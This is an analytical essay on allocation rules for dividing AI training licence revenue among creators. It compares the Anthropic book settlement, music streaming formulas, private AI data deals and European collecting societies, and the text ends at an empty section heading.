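# Who should govern the rules that divide AI training revenue among data contributors

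## What has to be decided, and who decides it today

Developers of generative AI train their models on very large collections of text, images, music and code, most of it other people's work. Some developers now pay for part of this material. Usually one company pays a single sum, called a pool, for material from thousands of people and firms (the contributors), and somebody has to decide how much each contributor gets. An allocation rule is the formula for dividing the pool, together with the procedure for applying it.

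The recent $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic gives an idea of what writing such a rule involves. Book authors brought the class action over pirated copies that the AI company Anthropic had downloaded. The payment settles claims over past copying and does not license future training, and Anthropic states in the agreement that none of its commercially released language models trained on the pirated files. The money still needed a formula, because the list of books ran to 482,460 titles. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives every title with a valid claim the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or an obscure monograph. Owners had claimed 440,490 titles by April, and the money for unclaimed titles raises the payment on the others because the fund goes to valid claimants. The Authors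 Guild, which represents writers in the United States, gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 a title, about 70 percent of the total, which implies a final payment of roughly $3,150.

The owners of each book then have to divide that amount. According to the Authors Guild, the default for books outside education is half to the publisher and half to the author, with co-authors dividing the author's half equally. Claimants who chose another option, and all claimants on education titles, follow their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' side proposed the default in September 2025 and made it optional because nobody could review every publishing contract. In effect, a small group of negotiators wrote the rule for nearly half a million books, and one judge had the power to refuse it.

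### Base, share and distribution

A figure like $1.5 billion results from several separate choices. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), an economics report for the CSPLA, the council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, divides the payment of creators into three steps. The first sets the base, which is the revenue that counts toward payment. The second sets the share of the base that goes to creators and producers as a group. The third, distribution, divides that share among individual works and their owners.

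Arguments about the base mainly concern how closely a given revenue depends on the works. A cinema's ticket sales count, for example, but its popcorn sales do not. For AI, Farchy and Blain would use revenue from deploying models, where companies earn money, and would include both the few large developers and the firms that build products on their models. The share has no comparable logic behind it and, by their account, mostly reflects habit and bargaining power. French book authors receive about 10 percent of bookshop revenue on average, and Spotify keeps about 30 percent of its own revenue. Farchy and Blain suggest that AI companies pay creators a low rate for general-purpose models, a middle rate for specialised cultural tools, and the highest rate where a model's output competes with human works.

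Farchy and Blain describe a Swiss calculation of the base and the share. Economist Ernst Fehr's consulting firm estimated what Google should pay Swiss news publishers for using their content in search. It started with CHF 1 billion of revenue and took 55 percent for searches that concerned news (CHF 550 million). It then kept 70 percent of that amount for users who would not have searched without the publishers' content (CHF 385 million), and gave the publishers 40 percent of the remainder, or CHF 154 million. Farchy and Blain consider the method very much open to dispute, and each percentage can be challenged. The percentages affect the size of the pool but not how much a regional paper should get compared with a national one.

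That last matter is distribution, which can change while everything else stays the same. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, a 2026 paper, models two creators whose works improve an AI system by different amounts, q_H for the better contributor and q_L for the other. Splitting a pool of T equally gives each creator T/2, while weighting by quality gives the better contributor T × q_H / (q_H + q_L). Switching from equal to weighted shares therefore moves T × (q_H − q_L) / (2(q_H + q_L)) to the better contributor from the other. With a pool of 100 and qualities of 3 and 1, that is 25. Prices, the platform's profit and the creators' combined payoff do not change.

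Developers and the public also have a stake in how revenue is divided among creators, because the division affects who contributes. In the same model, the cost of taking part rises with quality, so under an equal split better contributors earn less per unit of quality and have a weaker reason to join. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies the general version of this problem, in which a platform has a fixed budget, each contributor privately knows what participation costs, and each joins only if the payment covers that cost. The paper tests a rule that pays by Shapley value, a textbook measure of fair division that averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the group could have assembled. It constructs a case in which this rule has no stable outcome, because whoever is in the group, someone wants to leave or someone outside wants to join.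 A simpler rule, which pays each contributor what the group would lose if that contributor alone left, always has a stable outcome. When every contributor's cost is small relative to the budget, this rule gives the platform at least about half of the best value it could have had, though it may leave part of the budget unspent.

So the formula affects which works a developer can get at all, as well as who gets the money. In disputes over base and share, a few large buyers face the sellers as a group, and each side can hire lawyers or lobby. Distribution instead sets contributors against one another, often after the buyer has paid and is no longer involved, and a photographer with forty pictures in a collection of millions has no practical way to take part. The question of who should govern the rule is therefore mainly about distribution, though base and share matter where they limit what there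 is to divide.

### What triggers a payment

An allocation rule must also specify what triggers payment. Three options are in use or under discussion. The developer can pay a one-time fee for training, give contributors a share of revenue each month or year, or make a small payment for every answer, image or song the model generates.

Fees are the most common form of payment. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) describes the Associated Press's two-year flat-fee licence and News Corp's deal of roughly $250 million over five years as typical of news, with no public sign of extra payment for further use or retraining. The image library Shutterstock shares part of its AI training income with contributors, under a model known in the trade as "pay to train". It pays by the number of images, regardless of quality, so someone with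 200 images in the dataset receives twice as much as someone with 100. Farchy and Blain cite an estimate of $0.0078 per image every six months, or $46 for the average portfolio, though it is based on a sample of only 58 people.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why music creators receive fixed fees instead of royalties, which would let them gain from an AI model's success. In the paper's model, a platform pays each creator a fixed fee f plus a royalty rate ρ times v, the revenue it credits to the creator's catalogue. Creators dislike volatile income, so a platform that pays a royalty must also raise the fee to compensate them for the risk. A platform that cares only about profit therefore sets ρ to zero. This explains the fixed fee without assuming ill will by the platform. Unequal bargaining power would produce the same contracts, so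 the deals alone do not show which cause is at work.

The best-known argument for paying data contributors based on AI outputs comes from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In *How to Fix "AI's Original Sin"* (2024), he objects to upfront fees because only the richest developers can afford them, they are too small to sustain creative work over time, and the money often stops with intermediaries. His company runs a service that searches its library of books and videos, answers questions from what it finds, and pays authors in proportion to the role of their content in the answer. *Dream machine*, a 2026 paper on the creative economy, describes a more ambitious proposal associated with the company Musical AI, in which an AI platform would compute how much each item of training data contributed to each output and pay royalties accordingly.

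These two schemes look alike but need very different information. O'Reilly's system retrieves particular documents when it answers, so the company has a record of what it used. Training data affect a model's output only through billions of adjusted parameters, so somebody has to estimate their contribution with data attribution, a family of methods that try to measure how much a piece of training data influenced a model or one of its outputs. A one-off fee paid per head needs no such estimate, which is a good part of its appeal.

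### Who writes the rule now

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known data deals. The parties disclosed no amount in 57 of them. Only six deals mention any revenue share for the people who made the data, and only one of those six has a published figure, $2,500. The disclosed deals without a revenue share add up to $677.3 million. Deals that never became public may treat contributors better, but there is no public evidence that they do.

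In most of these deals the seller is an aggregator, a company that holds many people's work under its terms of service, and the aggregator decides what to pass on. Shutterstock chose to divide the money by number of images. The discussion site Reddit earned $203 million from data licences up to early 2024 and, Jia and colleagues report, paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Paying nothing is also an allocation rule, and contributors had no vote on it. According to *Dream machine*, large music deals such as the one between Stability AI and Universal Music settle permission with the label, and each creator's share then depends on the label's existing royalty arrangements. The money is therefore divided under thousands of contracts, most of which predate generative AI.

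The book settlement is unusual in having a published formula and a judge. Elsewhere, the party that signs with the developer writes the rule, and outsiders can rarely read it.

### The comparison with music streaming

Little is on record about AI deals, so the obvious place to look for evidence is music streaming, where services have divided a common pool by formula for some fifteen years. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that the services collect everyone's subscription fees and divide a portion of the total by all the plays of all the music. The main alternative to that formula has been under discussion for most of that time. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), a study by France's national centre for music, defines both exactly.

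A stream is a play of at least 30 consecutive seconds. Under the pro rata rule, which most services use, a track receives R × s / S, where R is the month's pool after the service has taken its cut, s is the track's number of streams, and S is the total for all tracks. Under the user-centric rule, the service does this calculation separately for each subscriber. If a subscriber's fee puts F into the pool and k of that subscriber's n streams went to a track, the track receives F × k / n from that subscriber. Its total is the sum over all subscribers.

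Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers who each pay 7 into the pool. In one month, the first plays artist X 90 times and the second plays artist Y 10 times. Pro rata division splits the 14 equally across all 100 streams, so each stream earns 0.14, X receives 12.60 and Y receives 1.40. This means 5.60 of the second subscriber's 7 goes to an artist that subscriber never played. User-centric division gives each subscriber's fee to the artists they played, so X and Y receive 7 each, and a play of Y earns nine times as much as a play of X. Neither result is plainly the fair one, because pro rata treats every stream as equal while user-centric treats every subscriber as equal, and choosing between them is a value judgment that can't be settled by arithmetic.

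Newer rules, called artist-centric, keep the pro rata pool but give extra weight to chosen artists or to streams that the listener sought out. Suppose a sought-out play counts double, the second subscriber searched for Y every time, and the first let an automatic playlist run. Y now has 20 weighted streams against X's 90, so Y gets 2.55 of the 14 and X gets 11.45. Farchy and Blain call this approach contractual, and the parties to the contract do set the weight, which is two in this example. Simulations on real listening data show how much such choices matter across a whole market.

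Music streaming resembles AI training in several respects. Many claimants, most of them small, share a common pool. One party, the streaming service, holds the data on which the payments depend. It counts the streams, calculates the royalties and sends distributors a monthly breakdown, just as an AI developer would hold the training records and usage logs. CNM also points out that its formulas cover only payments to the copyright owner, which is often a label. The artist's share then depends on a private contract.

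The comparison with streaming fails on measurement. A streaming service observes each play, so people can argue about whether 30 seconds is the right threshold without doubting that the play took place. Nobody observes how much a catalogue contributes to a model. Zhang and colleagues use separate symbols for the true contribution, which stays hidden, and the measured score, which determines what the platform pays. They call the degree to which the score tracks the true contribution its informativeness. In streaming, there is little doubt that the play count tracks actual plays, except in cases of fraud.

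Streams also add up. If artist X has 90 and artist Y has 10, their shares are 90% and 10%. But contributions to a model overlap, and Zhang and colleagues note that two musicians with similar styles add less together than two with distinct styles. A model that performs well without either one's work might perform badly without both. Before anyone can divide a pool by contribution, somebody has to choose a convention for dividing the overlap, such as the Shapley value. Streaming never needed such a convention, so its record is poor evidence on whether paying by estimated influence can work, though it is good evidence on what happens when one company holds the data and many people depend on the formula.

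### Auditable and contestable

No matter who governs the rule, contributors have more reason to trust it if it is auditable and contestable. A rule is auditable if someone independent of whoever computed the payments can recompute and check them. It is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it before a decision-maker who can order a correction.

The book settlement is easy to audit because its formula is crude. An outsider needs to know the size of the fund after costs and the number of valid claims, and the court has ordered the parties to file an accounting once they have paid out most of the money. Claimants can also contest their allocations, within limits. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, they were due a notice on 13 November 2026, could look up the allocation for each title online, and had until 20 November to dispute it. A disputed title drops out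 of the first round of payments but stays eligible for later ones. If its owners cannot agree, the Special Master, a neutral official appointed by the court, decides, and they cannot appeal.

All of this concerns how the owners of one book divide its payment. A challenge to the formula itself had to reach the judge before final approval. Two class members objected to the allocation plan, arguing that the dispute process left out authors' agents and that the Special Master would favour publishers. The court overruled both objections. So a contributor may have a good way to correct an error in one payment but almost no way to change the rule that produced it.

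There are other ways for a rule to be auditable but not contestable, or the reverse. The pro rata formula fits on one line, but nobody outside the streaming service can check a payment without the service's own count of streams. AI makes payments harder to check. Disclosure of training data, which European law now requires in some form, would let contributors see that a developer used their work. Farchy and Blain compare that to seeing which ingredients are in the kitchen cupboard without knowing how much of each went into the dish. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful, since the main attribution methods are public and an outside auditor could rerun them on a creator's behalf. But the auditor would need access to the model, which a developer can refuse.

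The rule could be set in three ways. Private contracts are the present default, and the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list of deals from an American association of copyright owners, presents them as proof of a "robust and expanding" market. Contributors could instead set the rule through their own organisations, such as collecting societies, which license rights for many members and distribute the income, or newer data intermediaries that would bargain collectively with AI developers. Or the law could set it, as the think tank Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes for the European Union, arguing that individual licensing reaches only the largest rightsholders and leaves out most training material. The case for each depends on five disputed questions of fact: how much the choice of formula changes who gets the money, what outsiders can check,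 whether anyone can measure a work's contribution to a model well enough to base payment on it, who can manipulate a payment rule, and whether the money reaches the people who made the works.

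## The case for leaving the rule to contracts

Supporters of private contracts argue that because copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it and at what price, buyer and seller can settle the division of AI revenue like any other term of sale. The Copyright Alliance (2025), whose members include AI developers as well as copyright owners, wrote in formal comments that its members have "embraced a free market" for licensing works to train AI. It argued that the real hindrance to innovation would be a system that undermines licensing.

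Contracts can be quick. In 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno, a company whose AI models generate songs. Warner settled in November 2025, and Suno promised new models built on licensed music. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno launched them on 9 September 2026 and said it would retire its older models the same day. The launch came ten months after the settlement, though more than two years after the lawsuit. By contrast, Farchy and Blain expect a compulsory payment scheme to depend on long negotiations with uncertain outcomes. They believe the flat-rate licence for online copying that France debated and rejected some twenty years ago would have made it hard for legal services to develop.

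Negotiation also lets the price follow demand. According to Farchy and Blain, press and music companies object that compulsory schemes treat all protected material alike and so lower the value of the most sought-after works. Film and television producers add that money arriving after a broadcast can't finance new programmes. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* puts the AI licensing market at $2.5 billion and cites a projection of $30 billion within the decade. The Alliance is an advocate, and it uses these figures to argue that American courts were wrong to disregard this market when they judged whether AI training harms copyright owners.

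The argument from price has a gap, however. Other sellers can learn from a price only if they can see it, and the parties disclosed no amount in most of the deals that Jia and colleagues collected. Sellers also bargain over whole catalogues. When Suno and Warner agree on terms, they set a price for Warner's music as a bundle, but no prices for individual songs that Warner could use to divide the money.

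For many creators, the most important argument for contracts is that an owner can refuse. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and labels, began automatically rejecting tracks made on unlicensed "pirate studios" such as Suno in April 2026, while signing partnerships with two other AI companies, ElevenLabs and Udio. In September, Believe licensed Suno. Universal and Sony are still refusing and suing Suno, which says its new models contain no data from either company.

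Many people want to be asked before their work is used to train AI. *Dream machine* reports that 88 percent of the 10,112 responses submitted through the online portal of a UK government consultation favoured licensing as the default, against 3 percent for the government's preferred opt-out model. People chose whether to respond, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion. It also concerns permission, and someone who insists on a licence may still want a public body to decide how to split the fee.

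### What the current deals contain

Contracts can also fit the terms to the medium, and the deals of 2025 and 2026 vary considerably. In music, Suno's agreements are among the most widely reported. Warner signed first, followed by the music company BMG on 12 August 2026 and Believe on 8 September. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks* (2026) reports that the BMG agreement covers recordings and compositions by artists and songwriters who choose to take part, and settles Suno's past use of BMG's catalogue. Around the same time, Suno committed to watermarking its audio and capped the number of songs a subscriber can download each month. A general law on AI training would be unlikely to contain such conditions.

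Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained the new models on licensed Warner music and its own user data, and is now adding music from BMG and participating Believe artists. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the agreements include revenue sharing with rightsholders but declined to disclose the financial terms.

Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote to staff that artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February. The public does not know what fraction of that goes to Warner or how Warner will divide it.

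Brody also said that the partnership should not be seen as a data deal, because its purpose is to build new products with the music industry. If so, the payments may reflect the right to use famous names, the end of a lawsuit, or a share in future products, rather than anyone's contribution to training. Universal's October 2025 agreement with Udio, another song generator, also mixes these elements. Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reports that artists will be paid from both the legal settlement and the new licences. Whoever divides such a payment must first decide how much of it is for training, and the contract may not specify this.

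Deals also differ in who can refuse. Believe and BMG describe artists' participation as a choice. Kyncl's principles, quoted in TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*, give artists and songwriters an opt-in for the use of their name, voice, likeness and compositions in new AI songs. The principles include no opt-in for training, which a record company can often approve on its own for recordings it owns.

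Farchy and Blain find that most press agreements concern fresh information rather than training. In January 2025, for example, the news agency AFP licensed its articles to the French AI company Mistral for use in answers. Farchy and Blain quote a term under which the content will not train Mistral's models and works as a module that Mistral can unplug when the contract ends. One reason is that removing one dataset from a large model's initial training barely changes its performance, while the quality of an answer about this morning's events depends directly on having this morning's reporting. A uniform rate for all uses would not reflect this difference.

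Farchy and Blain nonetheless warn against setting prices by the stage at which a developer uses the data. A developer could buy works cheaply for initial training and then use them for fine-tuning, the later and more specialised training in which good data are worth much more. A carefully written contract can forbid this, but the seller still needs a way to detect a breach.

The Copyright Alliance cites Getty Images as a company that pays creators whose pictures go into its AI models. A speaker from Bria, which sells image generators, told Publishers Weekly that many of the company's content partners have become its customers and resellers. A picture agency that is both a content partner and a reseller earns money from the model's success in both roles, but its photographers share in the resale income only if their contracts provide for it.

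### Hired measurers

Contracts that promise payment by influence need someone to estimate that influence, and a small industry now does this. Its most prominent company in music is Sureel. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*, Sureel says it creates an "AI DNA" for every work, breaks the work into component parts and traces how AI models use them. It also sells audit and compliance reports and a service that tracks the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Musical AI, which is associated with the idea of paying royalties on every output, is in the same business.

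These companies work for organisations that hold or sell rights, or for the developer. The Swedish collecting society STIM named Sureel its preferred attribution provider in September 2025. BeatStars, a marketplace for beats, had earlier hired Sureel to block unauthorised AI training on its catalogue. ProRata, an AI search company that the Copyright Alliance praises, promises more than 500 publications attribution and a share of revenue, so the company that owes the money also does the measuring. Individual songwriters or reporters in these arrangements ordinarily deal with their society, marketplace or publisher, and depend on it for any information about their attribution scores.

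In June 2026 Warner agreed to buy Sureel. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform serving the whole industry, and Sureel's founder, Tamay Aykut, says rightsholders deserve to know how AI interacts with their work. But the announcement, as Music Business Worldwide reports it, does not promise that an individual artist could see how Sureel computed a score or have someone else recompute it. If a developer used Sureel to divide one pool among several record companies, Warner would own the firm that determines Warner's share.

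A defender of contracts can reply that clients who distrust Sureel can hire a competitor or write an outside audit into the agreement. That is a good answer for STIM or Sony, which have lawyers and something to withhold. It would give little protection to a songwriter who never hired Sureel, even if the scores were accurate, which researchers dispute.

### How Deezer and Universal wrote a streaming rule

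Advocates of AI licensing often cite streaming as their precedent. The Copyright Alliance says copyright owners and platforms worked out together the licensing questions that streaming raised. Publishers and labels told Farchy and Blain that free negotiation is what allows a streaming service to offer nearly all the world's recorded music. These services' licences are confidential, so the public usually learns of a change in the payment rule from an announcement.

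The artist-centric rule came about in this way. When Deezer (2023), a French streaming service, announced in March of that year that it would study new payment models with Universal, Universal's Michael Nash said there would be no "uniform quick fix", because the ways of winning and keeping subscribers vary between platforms. On 6 September the two companies presented a rule that they had designed from their own data. The joint release from Deezer (2023) and Universal sets out its main terms:

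- Streams count double for "professional artists", whom Deezer defines as those with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners.
- Songs that listeners actively engage with also receive a double weight.
- Recordings of noise, such as rainfall, leave the royalty pool, and Deezer intends to replace them with its own content.

Each of these numbers is a choice. An artist with 5,000 monthly streams from 450 devoted listeners misses the first boost, while an artist with 1,000 streams from 500 listeners gets it. Deezer defended the approach with evidence that 97 percent of uploaders generated only 2 percent of streams. Its chief executive said it should be obvious that the sound of a washing machine is worth less than a favourite artist's song, and many listeners would agree. But the figures don't establish that a stream of a small artist's song should count for half as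 much as a stream of a larger one's.

The agreement is good evidence for part of the case for contracts. Two companies went from a study to a rule in six months, fitted it to one service and published the thresholds. But Universal, which receives money from the pool, helped write a rule that applies to every other claimant. The release names no representative of independent artists or of the people who upload noise. On the day of the announcement, Music Business Worldwide asked whether Deezer meant to delete millions of tracks. The two companies said they would keep adjusting the rule together as new data came in. Songwriters entered the process later, when Deezer began studying a similar rule for their royalties with Sacem, the French collecting society that represents them.

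### Bargaining power and small catalogues

Farchy and Blain find that the creators' share mostly reflects habit and bargaining power. If so, a negotiated share is a poor measure of what creative work is worth. They therefore ask whether dominant companies negotiate on non-discriminatory terms, a question for competition authorities.

One answer is that most prices come from bargaining, and legislation doesn't abolish it. In Farchy and Blain's own example, European law gave press publishers a right to payment from online platforms without settling what information the parties would need to calculate it, and the right has been difficult to apply ever since. Another answer is that artists can take their next album to a label with better AI terms. This may well improve new contracts if labels publish their terms, but it doesn't help with older recordings, whose makers signed before anyone was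 selling music to train AI.

The value of a refusal also depends on the law. In the EU, owners can opt their works out of commercial text and data mining, and many hoped this would get developers to negotiate. Farchy and Blain report that French rightsholders who ask for payment generally meet a refusal to negotiate. Some developers deny having used the works, and some say they trained the model outside the EU. Others offer to remove the works from future datasets, which ends the discussion because they then have no reason to pay. Kyncl calls licensing Warner's "most effective lever" but told staff that legislation and litigation remain important. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies and notes that most depend on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without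 a licence. If developers win those cases broadly, many owners will be able to sell only access to new or private material.

Even where licensing works, it reaches the largest catalogues first. Farchy and Blain see little reason for OpenAI to pay a second newspaper in a European country for similar news once it has signed a renowned one. Small developers, meanwhile, can't afford to negotiate with hundreds of owners. An opinion article in DC Journal counters that AI companies and copyright owners have already struck hundreds of deals, if not thousands. But a thousand contracts could still leave out most contributors.

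Suno's agreements are a better reply. Its deal with Believe covers music from TuneCore, Believe's service for artists who release their own work, and Believe (2026) promises to compensate those who consent. Less than a year after Warner signed, musicians without a label could therefore choose whether to take part, on terms Believe had negotiated. Farchy and Blain suggest extending such access through a voluntary marketplace, where publishers, producers and collecting societies would offer defined catalogues to developers of any size.

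Competition law limits how far individuals who negotiate for themselves can cooperate. A record company with a million recordings bargains as one seller. But if a thousand independent songwriters agreed on a minimum price for AI training, American antitrust law would generally treat the agreement as price fixing, because the exemption for trade unions protects employees and not people in business for themselves. Axios concludes from the Suno and Udio settlements that record companies have great legal leverage when they band together. The companies sued together, but Warner then settled on its own. Musicians can also sue together, as the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell did in September 2026 when he and three fellow artists proposed a class action over Suno's use of their names and likenesses. But they can't safely bargain together to match the power a company gets from owning its whole catalogue.

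Collective licences are a partial solution. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that has licensed photocopying since 1978, now sells licences for AI training that are voluntary, opt-in and non-exclusive. Owners remain free to sell separately, and for less, so such a licence is easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to hold out for a common price. It is still a private contract with the buyer, but the organisation selling it must decide how to divide the fee among its members.

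## The case for organisations run by the contributors

Any body that licenses the work of thousands of owners has to divide the fee among them, and one long-established method is to let the owners vote on the formula. They will still disagree about it, but they own the organisation and can dismiss its directors. The managers of a collecting society answer to the songwriters, publishers or authors who belong to it, whereas Warner's managers answer to its shareholders when they divide money from Suno.

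Collecting societies already divide income from radio, concerts and photocopying, and several have begun to sell AI licences. Data intermediaries would also bargain for people no society represents, but they exist mostly as proposals.

### How a collecting society sets its rule

The members vote on a general policy, such as dividing radio income by minutes of airtime, and the staff turn it into detailed rules. Broadcasters and other customers report what they used. The society matches those reports to the works in its database, deducts its costs and pays the registered owners, who can complain if they think a payment is wrong.

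Suppose a society collects 1,000,000 from a radio licence and deducts 15 percent for costs, leaving 850,000. Stations report 100,000 minutes of music, so each minute is worth 8.50, and a four-minute song played five times earns 170 for its writer and publisher to share. The society cannot identify the music in 4,000 of those minutes, so it holds back 34,000 while it looks for the owners. If it cannot find them, it follows the members' policy on undistributable money. Members could also vote to count each minute of new orchestral music twice, which would slightly lower the value of every other minute. A vote is a reasonable way to make that choice because it depends on what kind of music the members want to support.

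AI disrupts the matching step, because a developer can list the works it trained on but not how much each one mattered. Members would have to vote for a substitute. They could pay the same amount for every work, or divide AI income among members in the same proportions as radio and streaming income. The second option is cheap and easy to check, but it sends AI money to works that are already popular, regardless of how much they contributed to the model. The third option is to buy attribution scores.

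Outsiders can often read the rules that members choose. APRA AMCOS, the society for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, publishes its distribution rules on its website.

### What European law gives the members

In the EU, *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) makes these practices legal duties. Every collecting society must hold a general assembly of members at least once a year. The assembly decides the general policy on distribution, on deductions and on money the society cannot distribute. It also appoints and dismisses the directors (or the board that supervises them) and, in most cases, the auditor. Managers must declare each year what they received from the society as staff and as rightsholders.

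Under the European Union directive, societies must also publish an annual transparency report, which the assembly approves. It contains the society's accounts, a description of its governance and information on any licence it refused to grant. Societies must pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money, unless they have an objective reason for delay. They must answer members' complaints in writing and give reasons when they reject one. Each country puts these requirements into its own law. Finland's act has applied since January 2017, and a public office supervises the societies there (Ekqvist, Oesch and colleagues, 2023, *Collecting societies*).

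A songwriter in such a society has far more formal power over the allocation rule than an author in the Anthropic settlement or an artist on Deezer. But members may not have equal power. The European Union directive allows countries to let societies restrict votes by length of membership or by the money a member receives, provided the criteria are public, fair and proportionate. In a hypothetical society of 10,000 members where 100 receive 60 percent of the income, the other 9,900 could pass any formula if each member had one vote, but the 100 could outvote them if votes were proportional to income. The directive also asks for fair and balanced representation of the different categories of members, which helps songwriters against publishers but does less for small songwriters against famous ones.

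One member, one vote has its own weakness, because the members with the most valuable catalogues can leave. The directive lets any rightsholder withdraw on no more than six months' notice, although the society can delay the effect until the end of its financial year. A majority that voted for a very flat formula might have less and less revenue to divide. The right to leave protects large members from small ones, but it protects small members mainly when they have somewhere else to go. Withdrawing a song from a society also does not remove it from AI models that have already trained on it.

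Members have not always understood how their societies work. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a seminar presentation that draws on Swedish experience, lists opaque negotiations and poor information for rightsholders among the societies' problems, though it notes that the directive has met some of the demands for transparency. Even with a published policy and a set of accounts, a member can't recompute a payment without both the customer's usage report and the society's matching data.

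According to the same presentation, customers have accused societies of abusing a dominant position. Two Swedish television companies did so in a case against the music society STIM, which charged them a percentage of their revenue. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that such a charge is acceptable if it is broadly proportionate to the music broadcast, unless another method could measure the use more precisely without a disproportionate rise in cost. If the ruling applies to AI, a society that charges developers a flat percentage of revenue is fairly safe legally while nobody can measure influence cheaply, but its position would weaken if attribution improved.

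### The first AI licences

In April 2025 the music societies of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden adopted joint principles on AI. Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025) lists three stages at which they want developers to hold a licence: training, providing the AI service and using its output. Under STIM's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, the training stage includes collecting the data and preparing it for the model, even if the developer hires another company to do this. The third stage would produce ordinary reports of plays, for example when a radio station broadcasts a generated song. But that song isn't in the society's database under any member's name, so the society would still need a rule for linking it to human songs.

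In September 2025 STIM launched a licence for AI music services, with the Swedish start-up Songfox as the first customer. Licensees pay fees and a share of revenue, and they must use technology that traces generated music back to the works behind it. STIM chose Sureel to provide that technology. Once Warner owns Sureel, STIM's members would depend on scores from a company whose owner also publishes music and competes with them for the money. Members can vote on STIM's auditor, but that doesn't give them access to Sureel's method unless STIM's contract provides it.

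In September 2024 GEMA, the German music society, proposed that providers of generative AI pay 30 percent of their net income from music generation, with a minimum fee, and that music creators also share in later uses of the generated songs. In Farchy and Blain's terms, the proposal sets the base and the share and leaves distribution to GEMA's members. Providers are not obliged to sign, and GEMA has taken both OpenAI and Suno to court.

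A common complaint is that AI developers refuse to negotiate. EU governments, many of them relying on their national societies for information, told the Council of the EU that collective licences for AI training are uncommon because developers are unwilling to talk, according to an MLex report carried by Lexis+. APRA AMCOS subtitled its statement on OpenAI "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay". The European Union directive requires societies and their customers to negotiate in good faith, but this does little when a developer maintains that it needs no licence.

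Societies have made more progress with their existing customers. Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension* explains that the Finnish society for texts and images extended its copying licences for companies and public bodies to cover the internal use of works in AI applications from 1 January 2026, without existing customers having to do anything. Authors and publishers had authorised the extension, which matters because the EU directive requires a rightsholder's specific consent for each right, category of rights or type of work that a society manages. The licence covers an office that puts an article into an AI tool, but not a developer that trains a model on millions of articles.

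Kopiosto's licence depends on authorisation from rights owners. Danish law also allows extended collective licences, which apply a collecting society's agreement with a customer to owners who never joined the society. Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, reports that the Danish Ministry of Culture approved the first one for text and data mining and AI tools on 8 December 2025. It covers organisations' internal use of literary works.

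An extended licence solves a real problem for the customer, because nobody could find and sign up every author. An author outside the society may receive money that would otherwise never have come, and can normally opt out, but has no vote on the formula. A society dominated by textbook authors could therefore decide what an outside poet's work is worth. The European Union directive gives non-members with a direct legal relationship to a society the right to information and to complain, and leaves any further rights to each country. In *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (2025), the Swedish legal scholar Johan Axhamn discusses the directive and also sees challenges under competition law. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reviews the voluntary, statutory and extended models and concludes that all of them have significant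 structural limitations.

The societies may also be selling licences for uses that need no permission. EU law already permits text and data mining of lawfully accessed works whose owners haven't opted out, and it gives research organisations wider freedom. Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, considers it obvious that nobody needs permission for uses an exception clearly covers, and equally clear that AI output containing protected works does require permission. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) therefore examines whether Nordic societies comply with the 2014 directive when they extend licences to uses that an exception may already allow. This concerns the societies' duty toward their customers as well as their members' income.

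Libraries make the same point from the buyer's side. Stephen Wyber of Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to knowledge, objects that researchers and businesses may face another licence, another payment or a ban when they use AI on material they can already lawfully read. In *Apply AI?*, Wyber (2026) also warns that copyright is poorly suited to the task, since most of the relevant training takes place outside Europe. If Wyber is right, part of the new money in the pool would come from universities and small firms while the largest developers paid nothing. A members' vote can't correct that, because the people who pay aren't members.

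Membership also depends on who holds the rights. Songwriters commonly entrust theirs to a society, while record companies own most recordings. Sanganee (2026) reports in *Nordisk kunstnerfront*, an article in the Danish left-wing paper Arbejderen, that record companies and technology firms increasingly sign AI agreements without the performers, and that performers' organisations across the Nordic countries have responded by demanding collective agreements like those trade unions negotiate. A singer who wrote none of the songs may need such an agreement more than a vote in a songwriters' society.

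### A data intermediary in theory

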